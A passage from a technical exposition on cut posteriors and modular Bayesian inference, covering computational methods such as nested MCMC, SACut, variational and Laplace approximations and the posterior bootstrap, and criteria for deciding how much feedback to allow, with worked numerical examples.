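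The two-instrument example is milder than the case they describe, because its downstream module is correct when the bias is 1, and only the prior is wrong. Under the narrow prior, the suspect readings never carry more weight than 100 trusted ones, however many there are, so enough trusted readings would outweigh them. With 10,000 readings from each instrument, the full posterior for θ₁ would be 0.01 ± 0.01. If the model had no bias parameter, the original data would give 0.998 ± 0.01, and more readings in the same proportion would only narrow the posterior around the wrong value. The cut posterior would still be centred on 0.

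The guarantee depends entirely on the upstream module. If the trusted instrument also reads 0.5 too high, the cut posterior concentrates around 0.5, and the error carries over into the estimate of the bias. There must also be enough upstream data to determine θ₁, because under a cut even a million suspect readings would leave the standard deviation of θ₁ at 0.20.

Jacob and colleagues warn that writing θ₁ in both modules assumes it means the same thing in each. When a model is wrong, the value that best fits the downstream data may play a different role from the one defined in the upstream module, and a cut keeps the upstream meaning. In the HPV example, the upstream module defines each prevalence as the proportion of women infected, but in the regression alone it would be any number that helps to fit the cancer counts.

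No similar guarantee exists for θ₂. If the downstream module is wrong, there may be no true value to recover, and the estimate is at best a useful summary given a sound θ₁. Even when a true value exists, the cut does not fix the downstream module's other flaws. The cut posterior recovered the bias of the suspect instrument because 10,000 readings outweighed the bad prior. With ten suspect readings, again with mean 1, it would have estimated the bias as 0.09 ± 0.10, about nine standard deviations from the truth. The full posterior with the wider prior would have given 0.88 ± 0.35.

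## Computing a cut posterior

Most Bayesian software relies on Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which proposes a random step and accepts or rejects it by comparing the density at the new point with the density at the old one. Only the ratio of the two matters, so the software does not need to know any constant factor in the density. The cut density, up to such a factor, is

p(θ₁) p(Y₁ | θ₁) × p(θ₂ | θ₁) p(Y₂ | θ₁, θ₂) / p(Y₂ | θ₁).

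The numerator is the full posterior, which is easy to evaluate. The feedback term in the denominator is an integral that depends on θ₁, so it does not cancel when a step changes θ₁. Outside conjugate models, this integral rarely has a closed form.

In *Stochastic Approximation Cut Algorithm for Inference in Modularized Bayesian Models*, Liu and Goudie (2020) explain why existing methods for similar unknown factors do not work for the cut posterior. Those methods simulate an extra data set from the model to cancel an integral over all possible data sets. The unknown factor in the cut posterior is instead an integral over a parameter, with the data fixed.

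### How the simple cut function goes wrong

WinBUGS and OpenBUGS avoid the integral by changing the sampler. An ordinary Gibbs sampler updates each parameter in turn, given the current values of the others. The "cut" function drops the suspect module's term from the update of θ₁, so each iteration

1. updates θ₁ with a step that suits the upstream posterior and ignores θ₂ and Y₂;
2. updates θ₂ with a step that suits p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂) at the new θ₁.

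If the second step draws θ₂ exactly from its conditional distribution given the new θ₁, the result is the cut posterior. For many models, the software can only make a Metropolis step, which proposes a move from the current θ₂ and may reject it. One such step preserves the conditional distribution if θ₂ already follows it, but θ₂ still follows the distribution for the old θ₁. An ordinary sampler would tend to reject a new θ₁ that made the current θ₂ implausible. The cut removes that check, so θ₂ lags behind the changes in θ₁.

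The two instruments from the previous section show how large the error can be. Given θ₁, the bias θ₂ is normal with mean m = 0.99 × (1 − θ₁) and standard deviation 0.01. Suppose the first step draws a fresh θ₁ from N(0, 0.2²) and the second sets

new θ₂ = m + ρ × (old θ₂ − m) + noise,

where the noise has variance (1 − ρ²) × 0.01². With θ₁ held fixed, repeated updates would settle on exactly the right distribution for any ρ between 0 and 1. A ρ near 1 corresponds to small steps. When θ₁ changes at every iteration, the variance of θ₂ settles at

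0.198² × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) + 0.01²,

but the correct value is 0.198² + 0.01².

| ρ | Standard deviation of θ₂ | Standard deviation of θ₁ + θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact draw) | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The mean of θ₂ is correct in every row. As ρ approaches 1, the standard deviation of θ₂ falls to 0.01, the plug-in value, so a sampler with small steps loses the upstream uncertainty that the cut should pass on. Plummer showed in 2015 that the distribution the sampler converges to generally depends on the proposals.

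Running the sampler for longer does not correct the error, and the usual convergence checks do not detect it, because chains with the same settings all converge to the same wrong distribution. A user can detect the error by changing the step size or the type of step and checking whether the answer changes. Yu, Nott and Smith (2021), in *Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models*, report that Plummer recommends such sensitivity analyses. A user can also check a quantity that the downstream data determine almost completely. Here the 10,000 suspect readings determine θ₁ + θ₂ to within about 0.01, so a standard deviation of 0.19 clearly indicates a problem.

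### A separate chain for each upstream draw

The obvious fix is to update θ₂ many times for each θ₁. Nested MCMC draws θ₁ from the upstream posterior, holds it fixed, and runs an inner chain for θ₂ until the starting point no longer matters. It keeps the last value or a few late ones, then repeats the process for the next θ₁. In the example, an inner chain of k steps replaces ρ by ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.9, ten inner steps raise the standard deviation of θ₂ from 0.05 to 0.14, and fifty raise it to the correct 0.20.

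Song, Pramanik and Datta (2025), in *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data*, call nested MCMC the gold standard and judge other methods against it. Nested MCMC needs only draws of θ₁, and its inner chains can run in parallel. But a thousand upstream draws require a thousand downstream analyses, each with its own warm-up period. The result is exact only in the limit of infinitely long inner chains, so in practice they need to be long enough that extending them doesn't change the answer.

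Plummer also proposed moving θ₁ to its new value in many small steps along a straight line and updating θ₂ after each one, so that the target for θ₂ shifts only slightly at a time. The method is exact only in the limit as the number of steps goes to infinity.

Coupled chains, which Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé described in 2020, remove the bias from the starting point. Two inner chains with the same target run one step apart and share random numbers so that they eventually meet and stay together. The differences between the chains before they meet are used to correct the first chain's value, which then has the right expectation after a finite run. Averaging the corrected values over the upstream draws therefore gives unbiased estimates of averages under the cut posterior. The method still needs a pair of chains for every upstream draw, and the chains may take a long time to meet.

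### Stochastic approximation

Liu and Goudie's stochastic approximation cut algorithm, SACut, reuses draws of θ₂ across different values of θ₁. It first selects reference values from the upstream draws, repeatedly adding the draw farthest from those already chosen so that the set covers the upstream posterior. It then runs two chains in parallel.

The auxiliary chain moves among the reference values and draws θ₂. Each reference value has a weight that rises with every visit, making another visit less likely. Once the chain visits all the reference values equally often, the weights are proportional to the missing integral, p(Y₂ | θ₁), at those values. Uneven visits are a sign that the auxiliary chain has not converged.

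The main chain samples θ₁ from the upstream posterior with ordinary accept-or-reject steps. For each accepted θ₁, the algorithm reweights the auxiliary chain's stored θ₂ draws by how well they fit Y₂ at that θ₁, then selects one. It rounds the stored draws to a chosen number of decimal places and samples the final θ₂ uniformly from the values that round to the selected draw.

Liu and Goudie prove that, if the parameters lie in a bounded region, averages from the main chain converge to those of a slightly blurred cut posterior. For a smooth density, each extra decimal place kept when rounding θ₂ reduces their bound on the blurring error by a factor of ten. Each new θ₁ requires a downstream likelihood calculation for every distinct stored θ₂, which can be as much work as a long inner chain. These calculations can run in parallel, unlike the steps of a single chain. Rounding limits the number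 of calculations when θ₂ has few dimensions. But with five parameters between 0 and 1, two decimal places allow about ten billion combinations, so a long auxiliary chain may rarely visit the same one twice.

### Variational approximation

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst chooses a family of convenient distributions and searches for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the target. Yu and colleagues apply this to cutting through a property from the previous section: of all the distributions that keep the upstream posterior for θ₁, the cut posterior is the closest to the full posterior. Their procedure

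1. fits a distribution q(θ₁) to the upstream posterior;
2. holds q(θ₁) fixed and fits q(θ₂ | θ₁) by maximising the average of log p(Y₂ | θ₁, θ₂) + log p(θ₂ | θ₁) − log q(θ₂ | θ₁).

The second step averages over q. The feedback term would add only the average of log p(Y₂ | θ₁) under q(θ₁), which is now constant, so it need not be calculated.

Yu and colleagues report that this variational approach is about ten times faster than existing MCMC methods. Its accuracy depends on the approximating family. The simplest, mean-field, treats θ₁ and θ₂ as independent. In their test with 100 trusted and 1,000 suspect readings, it recovered the cut distribution of θ₁ exactly but made the distribution of the bias θ₂ too narrow. For their settings, the standard deviation of θ₂ works out at 0.03 instead of 0.095. Mean-field repeats the plug-in error because it fixes θ₁ at a point estimate when computing the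 spread of θ₂. A family that lets θ₂ depend on θ₁ avoids this, but a normal distribution still cannot reproduce a skewed posterior or one with several peaks.

### Laplace approximations

With plenty of data, a normal approximation may be enough. *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob, 2021) centres one on the best θ₁ for the upstream module and the best θ₂ for the downstream module at that θ₁. The widths come from the curvature of the log densities at these points. The variance of θ₂ combines its uncertainty at a fixed θ₁ with the uncertainty about θ₁. Under the paper's conditions and with a fixed number of parameters, the approximation error shrinks as 1/√N. On the HPV data, with only 13 countries, the approximation was reasonable but missed the skewness of the cut posterior.

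A joint normal distribution also forces the spread of θ₂ given θ₁ to be the same at every θ₁. But if the downstream readings follow N(θ₁θ₂, 1), the standard deviation of θ₂ given θ₁ is inversely proportional to θ₁, so it is twice as large at θ₁ = 1 as at θ₁ = 2. Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, justify a conditional Laplace approximation that lets the spread vary with θ₁. For each upstream draw, the analyst finds the peak of the distribution of θ₂ and its curvature there, then draws θ₂ from the matching normal distribution. This takes one optimisation per upstream draw instead of an inner chain. Pompe and colleagues suggest that the changes in spread may disappear in the large-sample limit, but leave the question open. At realistic sample sizes the changes can still be large, as in the example.

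Both approximations require a smooth downstream likelihood. Pompe and colleagues give a counterexample from a study of labour training and income, where the downstream model groups people into five categories by propensity score. A tiny change in θ₁ almost never moves anyone to another category, so the derivative with respect to θ₁ is zero and the joint approximation leaves out the upstream uncertainty.

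### The posterior bootstrap

Even an exact cut posterior may have the wrong width, since each module can suffer from the mismatch between posterior variance and sandwich variance. Pompe and colleagues' posterior bootstrap corrects this by generating a different distribution with the same centre in large samples. To produce one draw, it

1. gives every observation a random weight from an exponential distribution with mean 1;
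2. finds the θ₁ that maximises the weighted upstream log-likelihood, plus the log prior;
3. holds that θ₁ fixed and finds the θ₂ that maximises the weighted downstream log-likelihood, plus the log prior.

If the two modules describe the same people or objects, each one gets the same weight in both, which preserves any correlation between the modules. Independent data sets get separate weights. The draws can run in parallel and need no MCMC. Because the method keeps one best value per reweighting, its variance is the sandwich variance, without the model variance that bagging adds.

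Pompe and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the posterior bootstrap's 95% intervals contain the two-step pseudo-true value in 95% of data sets, even when both modules are wrong. The cut posterior's intervals also achieve this coverage when each module's assumed variance is right and the errors in the two modules are unrelated. They check coverage on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 observations each, using the Laplace approximation to the cut posterior.

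| Simulated errors | Parameter | Cut posterior | Posterior bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, variance as assumed | θ₁ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| | θ₂ | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| | θ₁ + θ₂ | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Correlated, downstream variance doubled | θ₁ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| | θ₂ | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| | θ₁ + θ₂ | 0.84 | 0.94 |

This coverage applies only to the pseudo-true value. In this simulation, the true slope of the downstream outcome on its predictor was 1. The model wrongly assumed that the downstream intercept equalled the upstream mean, which moved the pseudo-true slope to 1.5. With correlated errors, the bootstrap interval for the slope extends only about 0.07 either side of a point near 1.5, so it reliably misses the true slope.

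The method works for the labour-training model, where it gave slightly narrower intervals than the cut posterior. Its intervals were wider on the HPV data, but 13 countries are too few to judge which width is right using large-sample theory. Pompe and colleagues recommend also computing the Laplace approximation, because in large samples a difference between the two reflects the amount of misspecification.

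### When only the upstream draws are available

Research groups often publish posterior draws without the data behind them, perhaps because the data are private or the analysis is too large to repeat. Nested MCMC can use such draws but may be too slow, and earlier variational methods need the upstream model and data. NeVI-Cut, a variational method by Song and colleagues, needs neither. It replaces the second stage's average over the upstream posterior with an average over the published draws.

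For the distribution of θ₂ given θ₁ they use a conditional normalising flow. This is a neural network that takes θ₁ and random noise as inputs and returns a value of θ₂, with a structure that makes the density of the output easy to calculate. Training repeats three steps:

1. pair each upstream draw with fresh noise and compute θ₂;
2. score each pair by its downstream log-likelihood and log prior, plus a term that measures how much the network spreads the noise out;
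3. adjust the network to raise the average score, and stop when it no longer improves.

Without the spreading term, the network would learn to return the single best θ₂ every time. After training, passing each upstream draw through the network with new noise gives a draw from the approximate cut posterior.

Song and colleagues prove that a large enough network, trained on enough upstream draws, can bring the KL divergence from the cut posterior below any chosen level. The draws may come from MCMC. The result applies to the best possible network, which training may not find. Their bound on the network's size grows exponentially with the number of upstream parameters.

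They tested the method on four real problems. The distance in the table is the Wasserstein distance from the nested MCMC result, a measure of how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It depends on the parameters' units, so distances can be compared only within a row. The parametric method uses a standard family, such as the normal, in place of the network.

| Problem | Parameters, upstream / downstream | Nested MCMC, time | NeVI-Cut, time | NeVI-Cut, distance | Parametric, distance |
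|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV and cervical cancer | 13 / 2 | 1.5 min | 1.2 min | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Causes of newborn deaths, Mozambique | 20 / 5 | 5.2–5.7 min | 3.8–4.0 min | 0.05–0.08 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Causes of child deaths, Mozambique | 56 / 8 | 9.6–11.3 min | 5.9–6.2 min | 0.07–0.08 | 0.15–0.34 |
| Air pollution and heart disease, California | 42 / 2,737 | 330 h | 35 h | 0.005 | 0.025 |

The ranges for Mozambique cover three algorithms that assign a cause of death from interviews with caregivers. The upstream draws are samples of each algorithm's error rates. Some of the cut posteriors were skewed or had several peaks. NeVI-Cut reproduced these shapes, while the parametric versions mostly smoothed them away.

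The speedup is modest on the small problems and roughly tenfold in California, where the parametric method took 1.8 hours. It gave similar averages for the regional effects, but it understated the uncertainty about the link between pollution and deaths and did not capture the greater uncertainty near the state's borders.

The fourth problem, locating medieval documents from their spelling, had 9,503 upstream and 574 downstream parameters. Nested MCMC was infeasible, so Song and colleagues withheld the known locations of 40 documents and compared predictions. NeVI-Cut's predictions were an average distance of 0.28 from the true locations, compared with 0.27 for an earlier neural method that also uses the upstream data. The two methods predicted about equally well, but this comparison does not measure how close either is to the exact cut posterior.

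### Which method suits which problem

| Problem | Method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| θ₂ can be drawn exactly given θ₁ | Two-step draw, or the simple cut function | That the software really makes exact draws |
| The downstream model is quick to fit | Nested MCMC | That longer inner chains give the same answer |
| Unbiased averages matter and inner chains mix well | Coupled chains | How long the chains take to meet |
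| Few downstream parameters and many processors | SACut | Even visits to the reference values, and the effect of another decimal place |
| Large samples and a smooth likelihood | Conditional Laplace | A full inner chain at a few values of θ₁ |
| Both modules may have the wrong variance, and coverage matters | Posterior bootstrap | That the two-step pseudo-true value is the quantity of interest |
| A large downstream model, with upstream data available | Variational approximation | Whether a more flexible family widens the result |
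| A large downstream model, with only upstream draws | NeVI-Cut | A full inner chain at a few of the draws |

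## Deciding whether to cut, and how far

A cut protects the estimate of θ₁ from errors in the downstream module, but it also discards the information in Y₂ about θ₁. If the downstream module is only slightly wrong, losing this information can reduce accuracy more than the error would. Expected squared error combines both effects, because it equals the squared bias of an estimate plus its variance over repeated data sets.

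### The break-even bias

In the example with 25 trusted and 10,000 suspect readings, suppose the suspect instrument's real bias is b. The cut estimate of θ₁ is the mean of the trusted readings, which is unbiased and has variance 1/25, so its expected squared error is 0.04 whatever b is.

The full posterior mean gives the suspect mean a weight of 99/124, or 0.80, and the trusted mean a weight of 0.20. It is therefore wrong by 0.80b on average. Its variance is 0.20² × 1/25 + 0.80² × 1/10,000, or about 0.0017, so

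expected squared error of the full posterior mean ≈ 0.0017 + 0.64b².

This equals 0.04 when b is about 0.25. The full posterior's error is 24 times smaller than the cut posterior's when there is no bias, and 16 times larger when the bias is 1.

An analyst who believed the prior for the bias, N(0, 0.1²), would never cut. Under that prior, the probability of a bias beyond 0.25 in either direction is just over 1%, and the full posterior's expected error, averaged over the prior, is a fifth of the cut posterior's.

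The analyst often cannot tell from the data whether the bias is above or below 0.25. The difference between the two sample means estimates b with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a real bias of 0.25 is hard to tell from 0 or from 0.5. More data may not help. If the model had no bias parameter, the break-even bias would be √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of trusted and suspect readings. This equals the standard deviation of the difference between the means. As the data grow, the analyst can detect smaller biases, but smaller biases also start to matter.

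### Letting part of the feedback through

An estimate between those from the cut and full posteriors can be more accurate than either. If b is 0.25, giving the suspect mean a weight of 0.39 reduces the expected squared error to 0.024, compared with about 0.04 for either posterior. The best weight is never quite zero, but it depends on b.

Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, define a family of distributions that runs from the cut posterior to the full one. An influence parameter η between 0 and 1 controls how much feedback gets through. To sample from the distribution for a given η, the analyst

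1. draws θ₁ and an auxiliary copy of θ₂, written θ̃₂, from a power posterior in which only the suspect likelihood has the power η;
2. discards θ̃₂, holds θ₁ fixed and draws θ₂ from p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂), using the whole suspect likelihood.

The density in the first step is

p_η(θ₁, θ̃₂) ∝ p(θ₁) p(Y₁ | θ₁) × p(θ̃₂ | θ₁) p(Y₂ | θ₁, θ̃₂)^η,

and the semi-modular posterior is

p_η(θ₁, θ₂) = [∫ p_η(θ₁, θ̃₂) dθ̃₂] × p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂).

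Setting η = 0 removes the suspect data from the first step and gives the cut posterior, while η = 1 gives the full posterior.

Suppose the suspect mean is 1, the trusted mean is 0 and η = 0.001. In the first step, the 10,000 suspect readings count as ten, so their mean has a variance of 0.1. The prior for the bias adds 0.01, giving 0.11, the variance of a mean of about nine trusted readings. The estimate of θ₁ is therefore 9/(25 + 9), or about 0.27. In the second step, all 10,000 readings count fully, so the estimated bias is about 0.99 × (1 − 0.27), or 0.73.

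| η | Quantity θ₁ | Bias θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cut) | 0.00 ± 0.20 | 0.99 ± 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.27 ± 0.17 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.12 | 0.33 ± 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 ± 0.09 | 0.20 ± 0.09 |
| 1 (full) | 0.80 ± 0.09 | 0.20 ± 0.09 |

Halving the power η has almost no effect, because 5,000 suspect readings are nearly as informative about θ₁ as 10,000 when most of the uncertainty comes from the bias. η is therefore not the percentage of feedback allowed through. In this example, trying η = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would miss nearly all the intermediate answers.

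The auxiliary copy is necessary because the first step reduces the suspect data's influence on the estimate of the bias as well as on θ₁. With η = 0.001, θ̃₂ is 0.07 ± 0.10. Adding θ₁ gives about 0.33, although 10,000 readings show that the sum is close to 1. The second step corrects this. Carmona and Nicholls point out that an analyst who only wants θ₁ can stop after the first step.

The second step needs the same methods as an ordinary cut. Carmona and Nicholls use nested MCMC and estimate that this typically takes about ten times as much computation as sampling from an ordinary posterior. The runs for different values of η can proceed in parallel.

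Carmona and Nicholls tested the method on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 25 trusted readings of standard deviation 2 and 50 suspect readings of standard deviation 1. The real bias was 1, and its prior had standard deviation 0.5. In this setting, the expected squared error for θ₁ is 0.16 for the cut posterior and 0.20 for the full posterior. The best single value of η, about 0.03, would reduce it to 0.14. When they used the best η for each data set, the estimate of θ₁ was closer to the truth than the cut estimate in 46% of data sets, the same as the cut estimate in 53.8% and further from the truth in 0.2%.

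An analyst should not expect to match the simulation's results. Moving the estimate toward the suspect mean helps only when the trusted mean is below the true value, and the analyst cannot tell when it is. The simulation probably used the true distribution to choose η, so its results show how much a perfect choice could help.

### A weighted average of the two posteriors

Frazier and Nott study how to choose the amount of feedback when the size of the error is unknown. With a fixed error, the cut eventually becomes clearly better as the data grow. To study a choice that stays difficult, they assume that the downstream module's departure from the truth shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the sample size. Standard errors shrink at the same rate, so bias and random error remain comparable and no test can reliably detect the problem. Real errors do not shrink as data accumulate, but the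 assumption represents an error about as large as the noise at the analyst's sample size.

Under this assumption, and with the upstream module correct, they prove that

- the cut estimate of θ₁ has no bias in large samples, and its credible intervals have the right coverage;
- the full posterior's estimates have the lowest possible variance, but also a bias of unknown size;
- both estimates of θ₂ can be biased, but the squared bias of the cut estimate is no larger.

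For a single parameter, the full posterior therefore has a smaller expected squared error than the cut posterior when its squared bias is less than the reduction in variance, as with the two instruments.

Their alternative is a weighted posterior, which mixes the two distributions of θ₁:

weighted posterior(θ₁) = (1 − ω) × cut posterior(θ₁) + ω × full posterior(θ₁).

It then draws θ₂ given θ₁ as usual. In their examples with squared error, the weight is

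ω = (cut variance − full variance) / (distance between the two posterior means)²,

with a maximum of 1, and a minimum of 0 if the full posterior is wider. When θ₁ has several components, the formula adds up the variances and the squared distances. The full posterior gets a large weight if it is much narrower than the cut posterior or if the two means are close.

When the two instruments have means of 0 and 1, the full posterior's variance is 0.032 lower than the cut posterior's and their means are 0.80 apart, so ω is 0.032/0.80², or 0.05. The weighted estimate of θ₁ is 0.04. If the suspect instrument's mean were 0.25 instead of 1, ω would be 0.80 and the estimate 0.16. The weighted posterior is simple to compute by mixing draws from the cut and full posteriors in proportion to their weights. Unlike the distributions of Carmona and Nicholls, it can have two peaks. With means of 0 and 1, 5%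 of its probability is near 0.80 and the rest near 0, so its standard deviation is 0.26, larger than the cut posterior's 0.20. Weighting therefore benefits the point estimate but not every feature of the distribution.

### When the cut estimate is inadmissible

Frazier and Nott prove that, under mild misspecification and certain further conditions, point estimates from the cut posterior are inadmissible, because estimates from a weighted posterior are at least as accurate whatever the bias and sometimes more accurate. The weighted posterior's estimates are also more accurate than the full posterior's if the bias is large enough. If the downstream module is badly wrong, the weight on the full posterior, ω, tends to zero as the data grow, and the weighted posterior approaches the cut posterior.

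The result is related to Stein's phenomenon, which is that pulling three or more sample means toward a common point reduces their total expected squared error, whatever the true means are. The weighted posterior similarly pulls the cut estimates toward the full ones, and the distance between them indicates how much bias to suspect. This distance is very noisy when there is only one parameter, so ω is often too large or too small, but the noise partly averages out when there are many.

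The theorem's main condition is that the cut posterior's extra variance, summed over independent directions, must be more than twice the largest value in any single direction. There cannot be more directions than shared parameters, so the condition requires at least three shared parameters. For the particular weight above, the total must be at least four times the largest value, which requires at least four shared parameters.

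The two instruments share only one parameter, and the theorem does not apply to them. For this example, the expected squared errors of the three estimates of θ₁ are approximately as follows.

| Real bias | Cut | Full | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.639 | 0.046 |

The weighted estimate is much better than the cut when there is no bias and worse when the bias is 0.5, although it does limit the damage from a large bias.

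Frazier and Nott ran a similar simulation with 100 trusted and 1,000 suspect observations. The weighted estimate had a smaller expected squared error than the cut estimate at every level of contamination, even with one shared parameter. But the largest bias in the full posterior's estimate was only 0.11, and the cut estimate had a standard error of 0.10. The table suggests that the weighted estimate's advantage disappears at about this ratio of bias to standard error, and the two methods did perform very similarly at the highest level of contamination. Over some range of larger biases, the cut estimate would probably have had the smaller error.

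In the same simulation, with one shared parameter, the cut posterior's 95% credible intervals contained the true value in about 94% of data sets at every contamination level. The weighted posterior's coverage was 82% at the lowest contamination reported, fell to 45%, and recovered to 58% at the highest. With five shared parameters, the weighted posterior's coverage never fell below 81%. The full posterior's coverage fell to zero in both cases. An analyst who needs trustworthy intervals for θ₁ therefore has a reason to cut even where the weighted estimate is more accurate.

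Frazier and Nott's other simulation uses the model with 100 groups, one of which has an outlying mean, to estimate the spread within that group. They made the outlier less extreme as the number of observations per group increased, and simulated 500 data sets at each group size. The table gives the squared-error risk, multiplied by 100.

| Observations per group | Outlying mean | Cut | Full | Weighted | Average ω |
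|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10.54 | 8,679 | 10.54 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.58 | 4.69 | 2.97 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.47 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

With an extreme outlier, the full posterior did very badly and the weighted posterior matched the cut posterior. In all the other rows, the weighted posterior had the lowest risk. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because the weight here depends on a single parameter.

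### Choosing by prediction

Carmona and Nicholls choose η by predictive accuracy, which they measure as the expected log density that the semi-modular posterior gives to new observations from both modules. They estimate this score over a grid of η values, using cross-validation or WAIC, a faster approximation, and select the η with the highest score. If the model is right and the data are informative, the selected η should be near 1, which gives ordinary Bayesian inference.

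Jacob and colleagues choose between whole distributions instead of tuning η, and they treat the modules in order. An analyst who wants θ₁ to keep its upstream meaning

1. scores each candidate distribution of θ₁ by how well it predicts Y₁, and keeps the best;
2. considers only joint distributions that have this distribution of θ₁, and picks the one that best predicts Y₂.

Downstream predictions can improve when θ₁ loses its meaning, so the order of the two steps matters. In the simulated study of treatment effects, the propensity module alone predicted who received treatment better than the full posterior did, with a log score of −632.9 against −664.4. The full posterior predicted the outcomes better than the cut posterior did, with −646.2 against −648.7. Choosing by the outcome score would have selected the full posterior, which wrongly put the treatment effect below zero, whereas the two-step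 rule selects the cut posterior.

The HPV data show the same disagreement across the whole range of η. Carmona and Nicholls found that η = 0 best predicted the surveys and η = 1 best predicted the cancer counts. A combined score would depend on how much weight it gave each kind of data, and the analyst would have to choose that weight based on the purpose of the analysis.

Scoring predictions separately for each part of a data set can also show where a problem lies, which a single total would hide. Jacob and colleagues simulated 30 studies of ten people each, with a true mean of 10 in the first study and 1 in all the others, and scored the predictions for each study. The cut posterior predicted the first study better than the full posterior did, and the two were about equal for most of the rest.

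Even a score on the trusted data can give the wrong answer. Jacob and colleagues score the full posterior on Y₁ by starting from what Y₂ implies about θ₁ and then predicting the trusted readings one at a time. They score the upstream module alone in the same way, but start from the prior for θ₁. The comparison therefore depends on how wide that prior is, even when the width hardly affects the posterior.

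Suppose the trusted mean is 0, the suspect mean is 0.5 and the prior for θ₁ is N(0, 1). The upstream module then scores 0.9 nats higher than the full model, so the analyst cuts. If the prior is N(0, 10²), the full model scores 1.3 nats higher, because a prior this wide gives the first few readings low predictive density, so the analyst keeps the full model. With 25 trusted readings, the cut posterior is almost the same under either prior. But if the real bias is 0.5, the full posterior's expected squared error is four times the cut posterior's. An analyst can avoid this sensitivity to the prior by setting aside some trusted readings for the comparison and using the rest to form both posteriors, though this leaves a smaller sample for each task.

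A distribution can also score well on prediction because its extra width makes up for noise that the model leaves out, as can happen when a power is chosen by prediction. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, the prior predicts better than the posterior for this reason, so choosing by score would mean learning nothing from the data. A cut posterior can likewise score better than the full posterior because it is wider, even if the full posterior has the better estimate.

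### Choosing by conflict or by purpose

An analyst can also compare the cut and full posteriors directly and cut if they disagree too much. If the whole model were right, including its priors, the variance of the difference between the two posterior means would equal the cut posterior's variance minus the full posterior's. For the two instruments, this gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.18. The observed difference of 0.80 is about 4.5 times as large, which is strong evidence against the model.

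A small difference is weaker evidence in the model's favour. A test at the usual 5% level would keep the full posterior until the instruments' means differed by about 0.44. If the real bias were 0.3, the full posterior's expected squared error would be 50% larger than the cut posterior's, but the test would detect a conflict only 24% of the time. Frazier and Nott avoid this all-or-nothing decision by weighting the two posteriors. With one shared parameter, the full posterior's weight is 1/z², where z is the difference measured in standard deviations, so it falls to a quarter at z = 2 and a ninth at z = 3. They also mention a proposal by Chakraborty and colleagues to set the weight with formal checks of conflict.

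Neither prediction nor overall conflict depends on which parameter the analyst cares about. Frazier and Nott recommend choosing a loss that reflects the purpose of the analysis and calculating the weight from it. When they calculated a separate weight for HPV prevalence in each of 13 countries, the weights ranged from nearly 0 to 1, so a single decision for all the countries would be wrong for many of them.

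An archaeological example shows how much the criterion can matter. Archaeologists measured nitrogen in ancient cereal grains from Mesopotamia to test whether, as cities grew, farming spread over more land with less manure on each field. Modern experiments show how manure affects nitrogen, but nobody recorded ancient manure levels. The trusted module infers these levels from nitrogen, and the suspect module relates them to settlement size through a coefficient γ. A negative γ supports the hypothesis.

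Under the cut posterior, the odds that γ is negative are 5.5 to one. Carmona and Nicholls's predictive score selects η = 0.82, which raises the odds to 117 to one. They argue that the cut makes the inferred manure levels too noisy and that this noise pulls γ toward zero. Frazier and Nott calculated their weight for γ and got zero, which means a complete cut. When they targeted the differences between five sites, the weights ranged from 0.2 to 1.

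The two methods therefore lead to opposite decisions about the same coefficient, whose true value is unknown. Selecting by predictive score can lead to more feedback because feedback improves predictions of nitrogen, while the weight for γ depends on how far the suspect module shifts γ. But if the noise argument is right, that shift is partly a correction, and it would be a mistake to treat the cut estimate as the unbiased one. Frazier and Nott's theory guarantees an unbiased cut estimate only for upstream parameters, and γ is downstream. A report of this analysis should give both sets of odds, because the strength of the evidence depends on how much one trusts the suspect module.

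### Other losses and more than two modules

A cut does not fix the downstream module's own flaws, so Frazier and Nott, in their work on generalised posteriors, combine it with a different loss for the suspect data. The analyst learns θ₁ from the trusted likelihood as before, then replaces the suspect likelihood with exp(−ν′ × loss). The loss measures the feature of the data that matters, and the learning rate ν′ sets its weight relative to the prior.

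Suppose 5% of the suspect instrument's 10,000 readings are faulty and lie near 21 instead of 1, so that the mean of all the readings is 2. The ordinary cut posterior still estimates θ₁ correctly, because the cut keeps the suspect module from influencing it, but it puts the instrument's bias, θ₂, at 1.98 ± 0.20. If the cut posterior instead uses the absolute distance between each reading and θ₁ + θ₂ as its loss, the estimate follows the median, which the faulty readings barely move. The estimated bias is then 1.05 ± 0.20, close to the value of 1 for the good readings.

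Each module can have its own learning rate. Frazier and Nott suggest a rate of 1 for a trusted upstream likelihood. For the downstream module, they hold θ₁ at its upstream estimate and match the information in the posterior to the information in the data. With a single downstream parameter, this gives

ν′ = J/I,

where J is the curvature of the average loss and I is the variance of its derivative for one observation. For a normal model that assumes variance 1 when the data have variance 25, the rate is 0.04, the same power that matched the sandwich variance earlier. In the absolute-loss example it is about 0.76. These rates correct the width of each module's posterior, but they do not decide how much feedback reaches θ₁. An analyst who wants less feedback still needs a cut or an influence parameter.

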